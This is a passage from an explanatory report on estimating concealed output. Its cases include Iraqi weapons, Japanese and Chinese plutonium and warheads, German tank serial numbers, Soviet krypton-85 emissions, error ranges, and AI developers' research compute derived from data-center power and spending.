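The agencies knew that Iraq had once made these weapons, couldn't prove it had destroyed them, could make more and had lied to inspectors before. These facts made hidden stocks a reasonable suspicion, but they did not show that any existed. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in September 2002 that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. In February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, warned against jumping to the conclusion that missing items existed, though he did not rule it out.

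The Silberman-Robb commission's 2005 report found that the chemical estimate relied heavily on sightings of tanker trucks. Analysts had seen trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons at suspected sites, and seemed to be seeing more of them in 2002. The commission pointed out that satellites had been photographing those sites more often, so the apparent increase may have come from more photographs rather than more activity. An analyst can check for this by dividing the number of sightings by the number of photographs.

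The biological estimate rested much more on a single informant, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories that did not exist. The error was mainly a failure to check a source. Capacity mattered less, though it made his story easier to believe.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in September 2004. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that production had resumed. Its searchers found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions. Iraqi scientists also explained why some of the records were inconsistent, saying that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to admit it.

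The agencies had been closer to the truth about capacity. The Survey Group judged that Iraq could have made mustard gas within months and nerve agents within a year or two, and that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once UN sanctions ended. He held back because ending the sanctions was his first priority. He also had a reason not to clear up the doubts about what he had, because he wanted Iran to stay unsure. From the same evidence, the agencies could have estimated that Iraq had no proven stocks, could restart production quickly and probably intended to do so later, and they would have been nearly right.

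### Japan's plutonium

Even in programs that hide nothing, the records don't exactly match the measured stocks. Japan separates plutonium from used reactor fuel in order to burn it in power stations, and it publishes a detailed account every year. In 2025 one group of its plants held 3.2 kg less than the records implied, out of almost 3,800 kg, while another held 0.5 kg more. Some of these differences are measurement error, and some plutonium sticks to the equipment.

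Japan is also the clearest case of a country that has the material for a large arsenal and has not built one. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), reports that the country held about 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2025, with about 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. The IAEA assumes that a country could make one bomb from 8 kg, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,200. An estimator who assumed that countries use all the material they have would conclude that Japan had at least that many bombs, when it has made none.

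The plutonium stock in Japan rose by 1.3 tonnes during 2025 because finished fuel for the Takahama power station arrived from France. An outsider might mistake the rise for production, but Japan separated no plutonium that year and loaded none into its reactors. The overall total stayed the same, and it has changed little for years. It was 45.7 tonnes at the end of 2018, according to The Japan Times (2019), which also reported growing concern abroad because plutonium can be converted into weapons.

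Other governments are persuaded mostly by evidence of what Japan has chosen to do. Japan has a policy of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose, and IAEA inspectors found no sign in 2025 that it had diverted any nuclear material or had undeclared activities. The policy is only a statement, and 44 tonnes is a lot of plutonium to hold while using none of it in a year. The inspections are much stronger evidence, but they cover only the present. A future Japanese government could decide differently and start with the material Japan already has.

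### China's warheads

China has no inspections of this kind. It has not reported its civilian plutonium to the IAEA since 2017 and has never published how many warheads it has. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known public count, about 620. American forecasts have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

| Forecast made in | Warheads forecast | Later American count |
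|---|---|---|
| 1984 | more than 800 by 1994 | low 200s in 2020 |
| 1999 | more than 460 by 2020 | low 200s in 2020 |
| 2020 | double the low 200s by 2030 | more than 400 in 2022 |
| 2021 | 700 by 2027, perhaps 1,000 by 2030 | still open |
| 2022 | about 1,500 by 2035 | still open, but missing from reports since 2023 |

A change in what China wanted would explain both kinds of miss. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always sized its force against the enemy its leaders feared most. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building and stopped producing material for bombs, although it could have continued. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and in 2015 and 2016 they set the scale of a much larger force. American forecasters in 2020 expected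 a buildup but underestimated its speed. They thought the stockpile would take ten years to double, but by 2022 the Pentagon's count had already passed 400.

The Pentagon's newest report, from December 2025, puts China's stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and describes production as slower than in previous years. The earlier pace was about 100 warheads a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think this projection simply extends the growth of 2019 to 2023. If China had 620 warheads in mid-2026, it would have to add about 85 to 110 a year to reach 1,000, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start of that year or the end. So the projection holds only if the slowdown was temporary or has already ended.

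Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how slower production can amount to what the Pentagon calls a "massive nuclear expansion". He is more worried than the Pentagon, and he notes that the Pentagon's report gives no count for 2025. One possible answer to his question is that launchers and warheads are growing at different speeds. China has built some 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles since 2020, and the Pentagon thinks it has probably loaded more than 100 of them, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The 320 silos would hold 320 warheads with one in each, or 960 with three in each. If China leaves many of them empty to confuse an attacker, the number of warheads could stay near 100.

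The present count also depends on the silos. Kristensen and his colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those, their count would be nearer 460. They assume that China has already made warheads for missiles it is still deploying. That is plausible, but including these warheads means that the two counts are not independent.

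China's stock of bomb material doesn't show how many warheads it has chosen to build either. Its roughly 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium are probably enough for a total of around 1,000 warheads, but not for 1,000 more than it has today. Two new reactors could supply over 330 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year if they work as planned. China insists that they are for civilian use, and at the start of 2026 it was unclear whether the first was generating electricity. Satellite images show construction at Pingtong, where China is thought to make the plutonium cores of its warheads. The construction suggests that China at least wants the option of building warheads faster.

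In *Global Risk*, the Federation of American Scientists calls the forecast of 1,000 increasingly plausible. That seems right for 2030, since the silos exist and the material probably does too. The forecast for 2035 is much weaker, because it depends on reactors that may not run well and on decisions that Beijing may not have made. Zhang expects the force's size to depend heavily on which missile defences the United States builds, so an American forecaster would also have to predict what Washington will do.

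## Checking the estimate against traces of output and stating its range

An estimate built from inputs can be consistent and still wrong, so estimators look for a check that doesn't depend on the inputs. The best check is a trace that only finished output leaves. A delivery of flour shows that a bakery has the ingredients for bread, but it looks the same whether or not the ovens work. A bread wrapper in a dustbin down the road shows that the bakery sold a loaf, while a box of unused wrappers in its storeroom is just another input. The U-2 flights over bomber bases were a search for evidence of output. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the measured ability of the models it releases.

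Unlike capacity figures, which tend to overstate output, an estimate based on traces is more likely to be too low, because traces appear only after the product does and analysts never find all of them.

### The German tanks

In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to estimate German arms production from the markings on captured equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the analysts made these estimates and compares them with German records.

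The basic idea needs very little data. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its enemy captures four, with the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. (The sample comes from Wikipedia's *German tank problem* (2024).) The factory has made at least 60 tanks, and probably more, since it would be a coincidence to capture the very last one. Below 60 there are 56 numbers the enemy hasn't seen. They fall into four gaps, one below each captured tank, with an average of 14 numbers in each. Adding one more average gap above 60 gives an estimate of 74. As a formula:

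estimated total = m + m/k − 1

Here m is the highest serial number and k is the number of captured tanks, so the estimate is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74 tanks.

An estimate from four captured tanks has a wide margin of error. If the factory had made 120 tanks, there would still be a 6% chance that four captured at random would all have numbers of 60 or below. The margin shrinks quickly with more captures. With 20 tanks, if the true total were 16% above the highest number captured, there would be only about a 5% chance of not capturing a higher one.

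The formula assumes that the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, and that every tank is equally likely to turn up. German tank numbers did have gaps. Each type of tank had its own range of numbers, and some central authority gave each manufacturer one or more bands within that range. A new model always started in a new block of 100, even if the old block was half empty. An analyst who treated the numbers as continuous would have counted unused numbers as tanks.

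The analysts found the problem in their sample of about 1,200 chassis numbers, most of which came from captured documents such as log books and repair records. Among Mark II tanks, 42% of the numbers fell in the lowest quarter of their block and only 10% in the highest. From this they worked out how full the blocks were. Gearbox numbers later made the job easier because they ran without breaks, and one or two recently built tanks were enough to update the estimate.

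| Month | Conventional estimate (tanks a month) | Serial-number estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The conventional figures, which were the combined view of American and British intelligence in August 1942, were four and a half to eight times the true ones. The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for June 1940 and within 10% for the other two months. Now I Know's *Tanks for the Info* gives a popular version in which the statisticians estimated 255 tanks a month and the true figure was 256. The serial-number estimates in the 1947 table are less accurate, but their largest error is 39%, compared with about 700% for the conventional figures.

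The tank case is better evidence for counting products than against measuring factories, because the conventional estimates do not seem to have come simply from measuring tank factories and assuming they ran at full capacity. Ruggles and Brodie explain how analysts made early estimates of German production in general, though not these tank figures in particular. Some analysts extrapolated from prewar data, using British or American experience as a guide, which is close to the capacity error. Others started from the number of German units and looked up how much equipment each should have had on paper, which measures what an army needs rather than what its factories make. Agents and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any rate of production. The analysts ended up choosing whatever seemed reasonable, and after Germany's quick victories in Poland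 and France they were ready to believe very large numbers.

### How traces mislead

Ruggles and Brodie plotted yearly estimates for seven types of equipment, and every large error was an underestimate. Among the tracked vehicles, the worst errors were for assault guns (guns mounted on a tank chassis). The analysts underestimated their production by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943, largely because the teams in the field had neglected to record their markings. A separate study of the guns themselves had pointed to the true level, but the analysts did not adopt its figures.

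The first report on V-2 rockets put the minimum built at 670, when Germany had built 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were experimental ones that the Germans had used in tests and numbered in a different series, so wreckage in London could not have revealed them. For later periods, when most rockets were landing on England and Belgium, the estimates were off by at most 17%.

The estimate of V-1 flying bomb production erred in the other direction. The bombs' final assembly numbers were too complicated to use, so the analysts relied on the numbers on the main components. From these they estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, when it had probably completed no more than 6,000. A shortage of sheet metal was delaying final assembly while the component makers carried on. Numbers on components such as fuel controls track the output of those components, which are inputs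 to bomb production. The analysts could see that their figure didn't fit the rate of launches, but they could not explain the difference until later.

A similar method worked very well for the Panther tank. Shortly before D-Day the Western Allies had only two captured Panthers to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould used to make it. The analysts estimated how many moulds existed, asked British manufacturers how many wheels that many moulds could produce, and subtracted some wheels as spares. They concluded that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, if assembly was keeping up with the wheel makers' capacity, and the true figure was 276.

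This was a capacity estimate, and it could have been as wrong as the one for the V-1. But the analysts also had a second method. For three other types of tank, they already knew the number of moulds and, from serial numbers, the output, so they applied the ratio of output to moulds to the Panther. That ratio reflected how hard German factories were actually working. The two estimates agreed, which was good evidence that the wheel makers had little spare capacity.

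### Krypton-85 and Soviet plutonium

Outsiders could not sample Soviet plutonium, but they could measure krypton-85, a radioactive gas released by the plants that extracted the plutonium. Krypton-85 forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor. It builds up in the fuel along with plutonium, and most of it stays there until a plant dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium, when the gas escapes into the air. Krypton-85 hardly reacts with anything, takes 11 years to decay by half, and spreads almost evenly through the atmosphere, so air sampled in West Germany contains krypton released in Siberia.

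Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985), in *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons*, used such measurements to estimate Soviet plutonium production. They took the total krypton-85 released worldwide, corrected for decay, and subtracted the contributions of nuclear tests and of plants outside the Soviet Union. The remainder, up to 1984, was about as large as the American contribution. They calculated that the United States had about 100 tonnes of plutonium in its weapons stockpile, so the Soviet stockpile was probably of a similar size.

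That last step assumes that most of the Soviet krypton came from fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. Plants also release krypton when they process fuel from power stations and submarines, so attributing all of it to weapons plutonium production gives too high a figure. Von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986) therefore called their Soviet figure a "rough upper-bound estimate" in a longer report the next year, *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*.

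The group put Soviet krypton releases up to the end of 1983 at 60 megacuries, give or take 10 (about 17%). Much of an error like that comes from subtracting known sources from the world total. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the world total is 100 units, give or take 5, and known sources account for 60, also give or take 5. Those errors are 5% and about 8%. The remainder is 40, and if the two errors are independent, it is uncertain by about 7, or 18%.

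The world total is probably the more certain quantity in the subtraction. *Krypton-85 datasets of the northern and southern hemisphere* (Kersting, Schlosser and colleagues, 2020) contains about 8,000 measurements from 60 years. According to *Update and improvement of the global krypton-85 emission inventory*, plants that process used fuel are by far the largest source, so bomb tests and reactor leaks matter little. Most of the difficulty is knowing how much each of the other countries' plants released.

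The method also works much better for a superpower than for a small secret program. If the remainder in the example were 3 units instead of 40, an error of 7 would be more than twice its size. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, warn that the gas already in the air from known plants may hide a secret one. They simulated the spread of those known emissions to learn how much the local level varies without a secret plant.

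Extending the Soviet estimate to 1991 gave an upper limit of about 140 tonnes of plutonium, give or take 20. Historians later published documents and memoirs on how the Soviet reactors had run. Diakov (2011) used these sources in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* to estimate independently that the reactors made 145 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium in all, give or take 8. About 15 tonnes came after September 1994, which leaves 130 for the period before. The krypton limit is slightly higher, as expected of an upper limit, and the two figures agree within their errors.

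Russia has never published the true number, so this comparison is between two estimates. The new documents narrowed the range considerably. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) put the remaining stock at about 145 tonnes, with an accuracy no better than 30% either way. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) gives 128 tonnes, plus or minus 8, citing a reactor-by-reactor calculation.

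### Combining the factors into a range

Diakov's margin of error of 8 tonnes shows how separate errors combine. He didn't know exactly how fast the operators had raised the power of each reactor, which could change the total by 5 tonnes. An error of 5% in the power they finally reached could change it by another 6 tonnes, and uncertainty about start-up periods by 0.3. These errors would add up to 11.3 tonnes only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. For independent errors, the usual method is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root. This gives 7.8 tonnes, close to the 8 he reports.

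Factors that multiply need slightly different treatment. The aircraft plant from the beginning has a rated capacity of 100 aircraft a year and a best estimate of 17. The estimator also gives each factor a low value, which the true value has about a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high value, which it has the same chance of exceeding.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
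| Share of equipment installed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| Share of time running | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| Efficiency while running | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.29 |
| Share directed at this aircraft | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Aircraft a year, multiplying down each column | 4 | 17 | 52 | 3.09 |

The bottom row is not the range to report. If the factors are independent, the chance that all four exceed their high values is one in 10,000. To combine them properly, the estimator takes the ratios in the last column, r₁ to r₄, and applies the rule of squares to their logarithms:

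combined ratio = e^√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)² + (ln r₄)²]

The result is 1.85, and 16.8 × 1.85 is about 31. The same calculation with the low values gives 8. So the estimate is 17 aircraft a year, with a likely range of 8 to 31. Setting every factor to its high value gives 52, and the rated capacity is 100. A computer can also find the range by drawing a random value for each factor several thousand times and sorting the resulting estimates. This method is better when the factors' ranges are lopsided.

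But the factors are often not independent. A government that badly wants this aircraft will give it more of the plant, add a shift and send the best engineers, which raises three of the factors together. If those three always moved in step, the range would widen to between 5 and 46, with the top most of the way to the all-high case. Factors can also move in opposite directions, as the number of Iranian centrifuges running and their average performance did, which narrows the range. An estimator who can't tell how closely the factors are linked should calculate and report the range both ways.

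A range also makes a trace of output more useful. If serial numbers from crashed aircraft later suggested output of 40 aircraft a year, the analyst would know that at least one factor was well above its middle value and could look for a cause, such as a new night shift or a cancelled rival project.

### When a planner needs the upper bound

The best defence of capacity estimates is that some decisions depend on the worst case. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Need Strategic Intelligence Economic War Potential* (1948) argued that the United States would not get time to mobilise before the next war and so had to know every country's economic potential in advance. A planner who needs three years to build a defence cares more about what the enemy's factories could make in that time than about what they made last month. Traces of output can't show that, and estimates based on them also tend to be too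 low. A general who trusted the serial numbers in 1943 would have met about three times as many new assault guns as he expected. McNamara made this kind of argument for building missiles against Soviet capacity.

This justifies asking for an upper bound, but not calling it a forecast. People making other decisions will also see the figure, and for some of them an overestimate is more dangerous. Allied agencies had put German tyre production at between 900,000 and 1.2 million a month, when it was about 186,000. A planner choosing bombing targets from these estimates would have thought the industry five or six times larger than it was, and might have passed over a target that a few raids could cripple.

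A usable label gives the limit, the conditions under which the plant would reach it, and the best estimate. For the aircraft plant, it might read, "The plant could build at most 100 aircraft next year, if the missing tools arrive at once, every line runs at its rated pace and the plant builds nothing else. The best estimate is 17, with a likely range of 8 to 31." The analysts who studied the Panther's wheels attached a similar condition to their figure of 270.

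The label should also state what could make the limit wrong. The first Soviet plutonium reactor had a design power of 100 megawatts, but its operators improved the cooling and the fuel until it ran at 900. A maximum calculated from the design power would have been too low by a factor of nine. Incomplete evidence can also make a limit wrong. According to the National Security Archive, the American analysts who thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb had failed to consider secret reports about the production of purified calcium in East Germany. Calcium is useful for making uranium metal, so the reports might have led them to an earlier date.

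Readers can still look for signs that an unlabeled number was originally an upper bound. The simplest sign is a change of wording. If the body of a document gives a number for what a country "could" build and the summary gives the same number for what it "will" build, somebody has dropped the conditions. Another sign is a forecast that is close to the plant's full capacity, or that omits running time or the share of work going to other products. Forecasts of an enemy's strength also deserve suspicion when they appear beside a count of one's own weapons, because the comparison may be between one side's maximum and the other's actual stock.

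The record of past forecasts can also reveal bias. If honest best estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, six independent ones will all be too high only about one time in 64. The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Releases Classified Soviet Policy Analyses* (1994) reported that Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, saw "an institutional bias toward worst-case scenarios" in the CIA estimates of Soviet forces released that year. This was one critic's impression, and the 1960s forecasts that underestimated Soviet missiles count against it.

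Probably the most reliable way to tell a forecast from an upper bound is to see whether the number changes when analysts learn about actual output. If they learn that the plant built only 15 aircraft last year, an upper bound of 100 needn't change, since the plant could still build 100, but a forecast of 90 should fall at once. If the forecast doesn't fall, it was probably an upper bound from the start.

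## Turning data centers and spending into an AI developer's research compute

AI developers rarely publish how much computing power their researchers use. Outsiders can photograph data centers and read reports of spending, so they estimate research compute from these, using a chain of factors like the one for the aircraft plant. They convert electricity or money into a number of chips, then work out how many of them the developer controls, how many are running, how many do research, and how many train the models it releases.

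*Research compute* is the computing power a developer spends on experiments, data generation and training. Most of the rest goes to *inference*, running finished models for customers. Because developers use several kinds of chip, analysts count in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips using the number of 8-bit operations per second listed in their specifications, so an H100-equivalent measures rated rather than actual performance.

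OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the easiest case because it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses.

| Step for OpenAI | Result | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 1.9 gigawatts | end of 2025 |
| Chips on that power | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | end of 2025 |
| Used for research (about half) | 0.87 million | 2025 |
| Used for final training runs (9.6% of research) | 0.08 million | 2024 |

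Stopping the calculation at the second row would overstate OpenAI's research compute by a factor of two. The last row applies a 2024 share to 2025 chips, so it is only a rough guide.

### From electricity to chips

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this power into a number of chips, an analyst needs to know which chips OpenAI uses, because newer ones do more work per watt. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs about 2,090 watts but has the rated performance of 2.53 H100s. The same electricity could run enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s.

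Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling earlier, allowing time for installation. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The assumption is reasonable because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts.

The power figure can be ambiguous because a data center also needs electricity for cooling, and its total demand can be 1.1 to 1.7 times what the computing equipment draws. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures most likely cover only the equipment, partly because if they included cooling, they would imply just over a million H100-equivalents, which seems too few. An analyst who starts from a site's grid connection will count too many chips unless they subtract the power used for cooling.

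The main figure for Anthropic's power capacity comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% of what OpenAI spent. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or if it pays less per chip because it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google. Epoch AI uses the memo's figure with a wider margin of error and estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

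An Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, provides a partial check. At the end of 2025, it held about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Anthropic also rents chips elsewhere, so its total could plausibly exceed a million, but the campus doesn't help much in choosing between 0.9 million and 1.6 million.

### From money to chips

Analysts can also start from what a developer pays for rented chips:

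chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour each, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

For OpenAI, this method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from electricity. The agreement is good evidence for the estimate because the electricity data come from a company disclosure and the spending data from press reports. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and electricity gives 384,000. Both methods count the chips OpenAI rents, so their agreement is not evidence of how many of those chips are in use.

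The rental price is the weakest part of the calculation. In August 2025, long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour. Google later agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are the newer Nvidia chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s, and the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. An analyst who applied the 2025 price to Google's payments would estimate about three times as many chips as Google is actually renting.

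Anthropic's accounts show the same problem. Its costs in the third quarter of 2026 included $5.0 billion for computing power on short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company says this currently costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity on contracts of several years (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its total for compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. If the short-term price was double the long-term one (an invented figure), the $9.9 billion bought only what $7.4 billion would have bought on long contracts. Spending rose 76% from the second quarter to the third, but the number of chips probably rose by less.

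### Whose chips they are

A data center's owner may not be its user. Colossus 1, in Memphis, holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. SpaceX owns it, and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, used it until SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site to Anthropic. The building would look much the same from above before and after the deal, so an analyst who missed the news would credit its compute to xAI instead of Anthropic.

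The count is also harder when cloud companies run a developer's models on their own chips. Microsoft does this to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, using chips that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out, and OpenAI could not move them to research anyway.

Google and Meta are harder because their AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Google rents chips to outside customers and also needs them for search, advertising, maps and translation. Meta needs them to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its social networks. Epoch AI starts with the chips each parent company owns, then estimates the share that is running and the share that goes to the laboratory. (Ranges in brackets are 90% ranges.)

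| End of 2025 | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's chips (million H100-equivalents) | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 2.31 (1.87–2.84) |
| Share running | 69% (55–88%) | 74% (62–91%) |
| Share for the AI laboratory | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Rented from others (million) | not counted | 0.09 (0–0.28) |
| Laboratory's compute (million) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |

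The upper figure for DeepMind is 1.61 times the middle one, compared with 1.26 times for OpenAI. Applying the rule of squares from the aircraft example to the three DeepMind factors gives the same 1.61, and the laboratory's share adds more uncertainty than the other two factors combined. If Google published that share and it was 46%, the top of DeepMind's range would fall from 2.55 million to about 2.1 million.

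There is little evidence on the shares. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's computing power for machine learning went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes some DeepMind work, because Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through the cloud. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepMind's training accounts for about 40% of Google's total. These figures are hard to reconcile because they would leave only 10% for running Gemini for the public and for everything else Google does with AI.

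Google reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google's figure also includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy, but its chips cost it much less per hour than OpenAI pays to rent chips. The spending suggests that DeepMind's research compute was of the same order as OpenAI's, but doesn't show which had more.

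Epoch AI acknowledges that its range for Meta is rough. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending for the year would go to its core business, including the systems that recommend content. This doesn't settle how Meta divided its chips, because capital spending also pays for non-AI equipment. Suppose 70% of the spending was on AI, and the core business took 51% of the total, including the entire 30% that was not for AI. The core business's remaining 21% of the total would then be only 30% of the AI spending. Meta also moved sharply toward advanced AI later that year, so its early statement may be a poor guide to how it was using its chips in December.

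### Chips that are not working

Chips take time to install after they are sold. The cloud company CoreWeave once took about three months to put delivered chips into use, but cut this to weeks by late 2025. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months, even though customers already had the servers. These uninstalled servers resemble Libya's crates of centrifuge parts, except that AI companies usually get their machines running.

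A short delay matters a lot when the stock of chips is growing quickly. If the stock triples every year, a three-month delay means that only 76% of all the chips sold are running at any time, and a six-month delay reduces this to 58%. Applying this discount to OpenAI's total would count the delay twice, because OpenAI's power figure already describes capacity in use.

The installation delay also explains most of the width of Epoch AI's estimate of the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million, or 22% of the larger figure and 29% of the smaller, which Epoch AI rounds to 20–30%.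 Including Google's and Meta's laboratories, the share was probably still under half. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other work. Using worldwide chip sales to measure the leading developers' compute would therefore give a figure several times too high.

Some chips sit unused for lack of electricity. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power ready. He didn't say how many, so his remark can't be used to estimate the size of the problem. Epoch AI points out that a large backlog can't last long, because customers would eventually stop buying chips they can't install.

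Chips in operation also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, most of them caused by hardware. It still kept training running more than 90% of the time by restarting from saved copies. Failures therefore reduce output less than one would expect from their number, if engineers can restart quickly. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour.

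Low utilisation while the chips are running causes a much larger loss. *Model FLOP utilisation* is the share of a chip's rated arithmetic that goes into the model's calculations. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the main stage of training at two Chinese developers, whose chips have the H100's rated speed but slower connections.

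For *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, the same article uses 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. Both ranges are assumptions rather than measurements, and the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about this stage. Experiments probably use chips less efficiently than large training runs do, because chips stand idle between tests, after failed jobs and while researchers look for mistakes.

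Epoch AI does not model utilisation, so its figure of 1.74 million for OpenAI is capacity. If OpenAI's research chips averaged 25% of their rated speed, the 0.87 million in the table would do as much arithmetic as about 220,000 at full rated speed. This correction matters for calculating how many models OpenAI could train, but less for comparing two developers, since it cancels out if both run their chips about equally well.

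### Research or customers

A developer can switch many of its chips between research and serving customers without any change visible in satellite images. To estimate the split, outsiders have to rely on financial accounts and press reports, which break down spending rather than chip use.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, out of a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion. That leaves roughly $2 billion for serving users. In 2025 the bill was $16.3 billion, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two uses. Epoch AI has also collected figures for Anthropic, from press reports, and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

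| Developer | Period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

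The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell by about a third in a year, even though the company's research spending rose. An analyst who applied the 2024 share to OpenAI's late-2025 chips would estimate about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for research instead of 0.87 million.

The Chinese companies' high shares probably reflect their small sales more than a stronger commitment to research. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in those six months, so it had few customers to serve. Gaining customers can therefore reduce the share of a developer's chips that goes to research, at least until it rents more chips.

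Counting chips at the end of the year causes another error. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 0.9 million over the year, of which about 0.45 million was available for research. OpenAI's research capacity at the end of the year was 0.87 million, and using that number to explain the models it built in 2025 would overstate the research compute available by nearly a factor of two.

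### What Anthropic's filing adds

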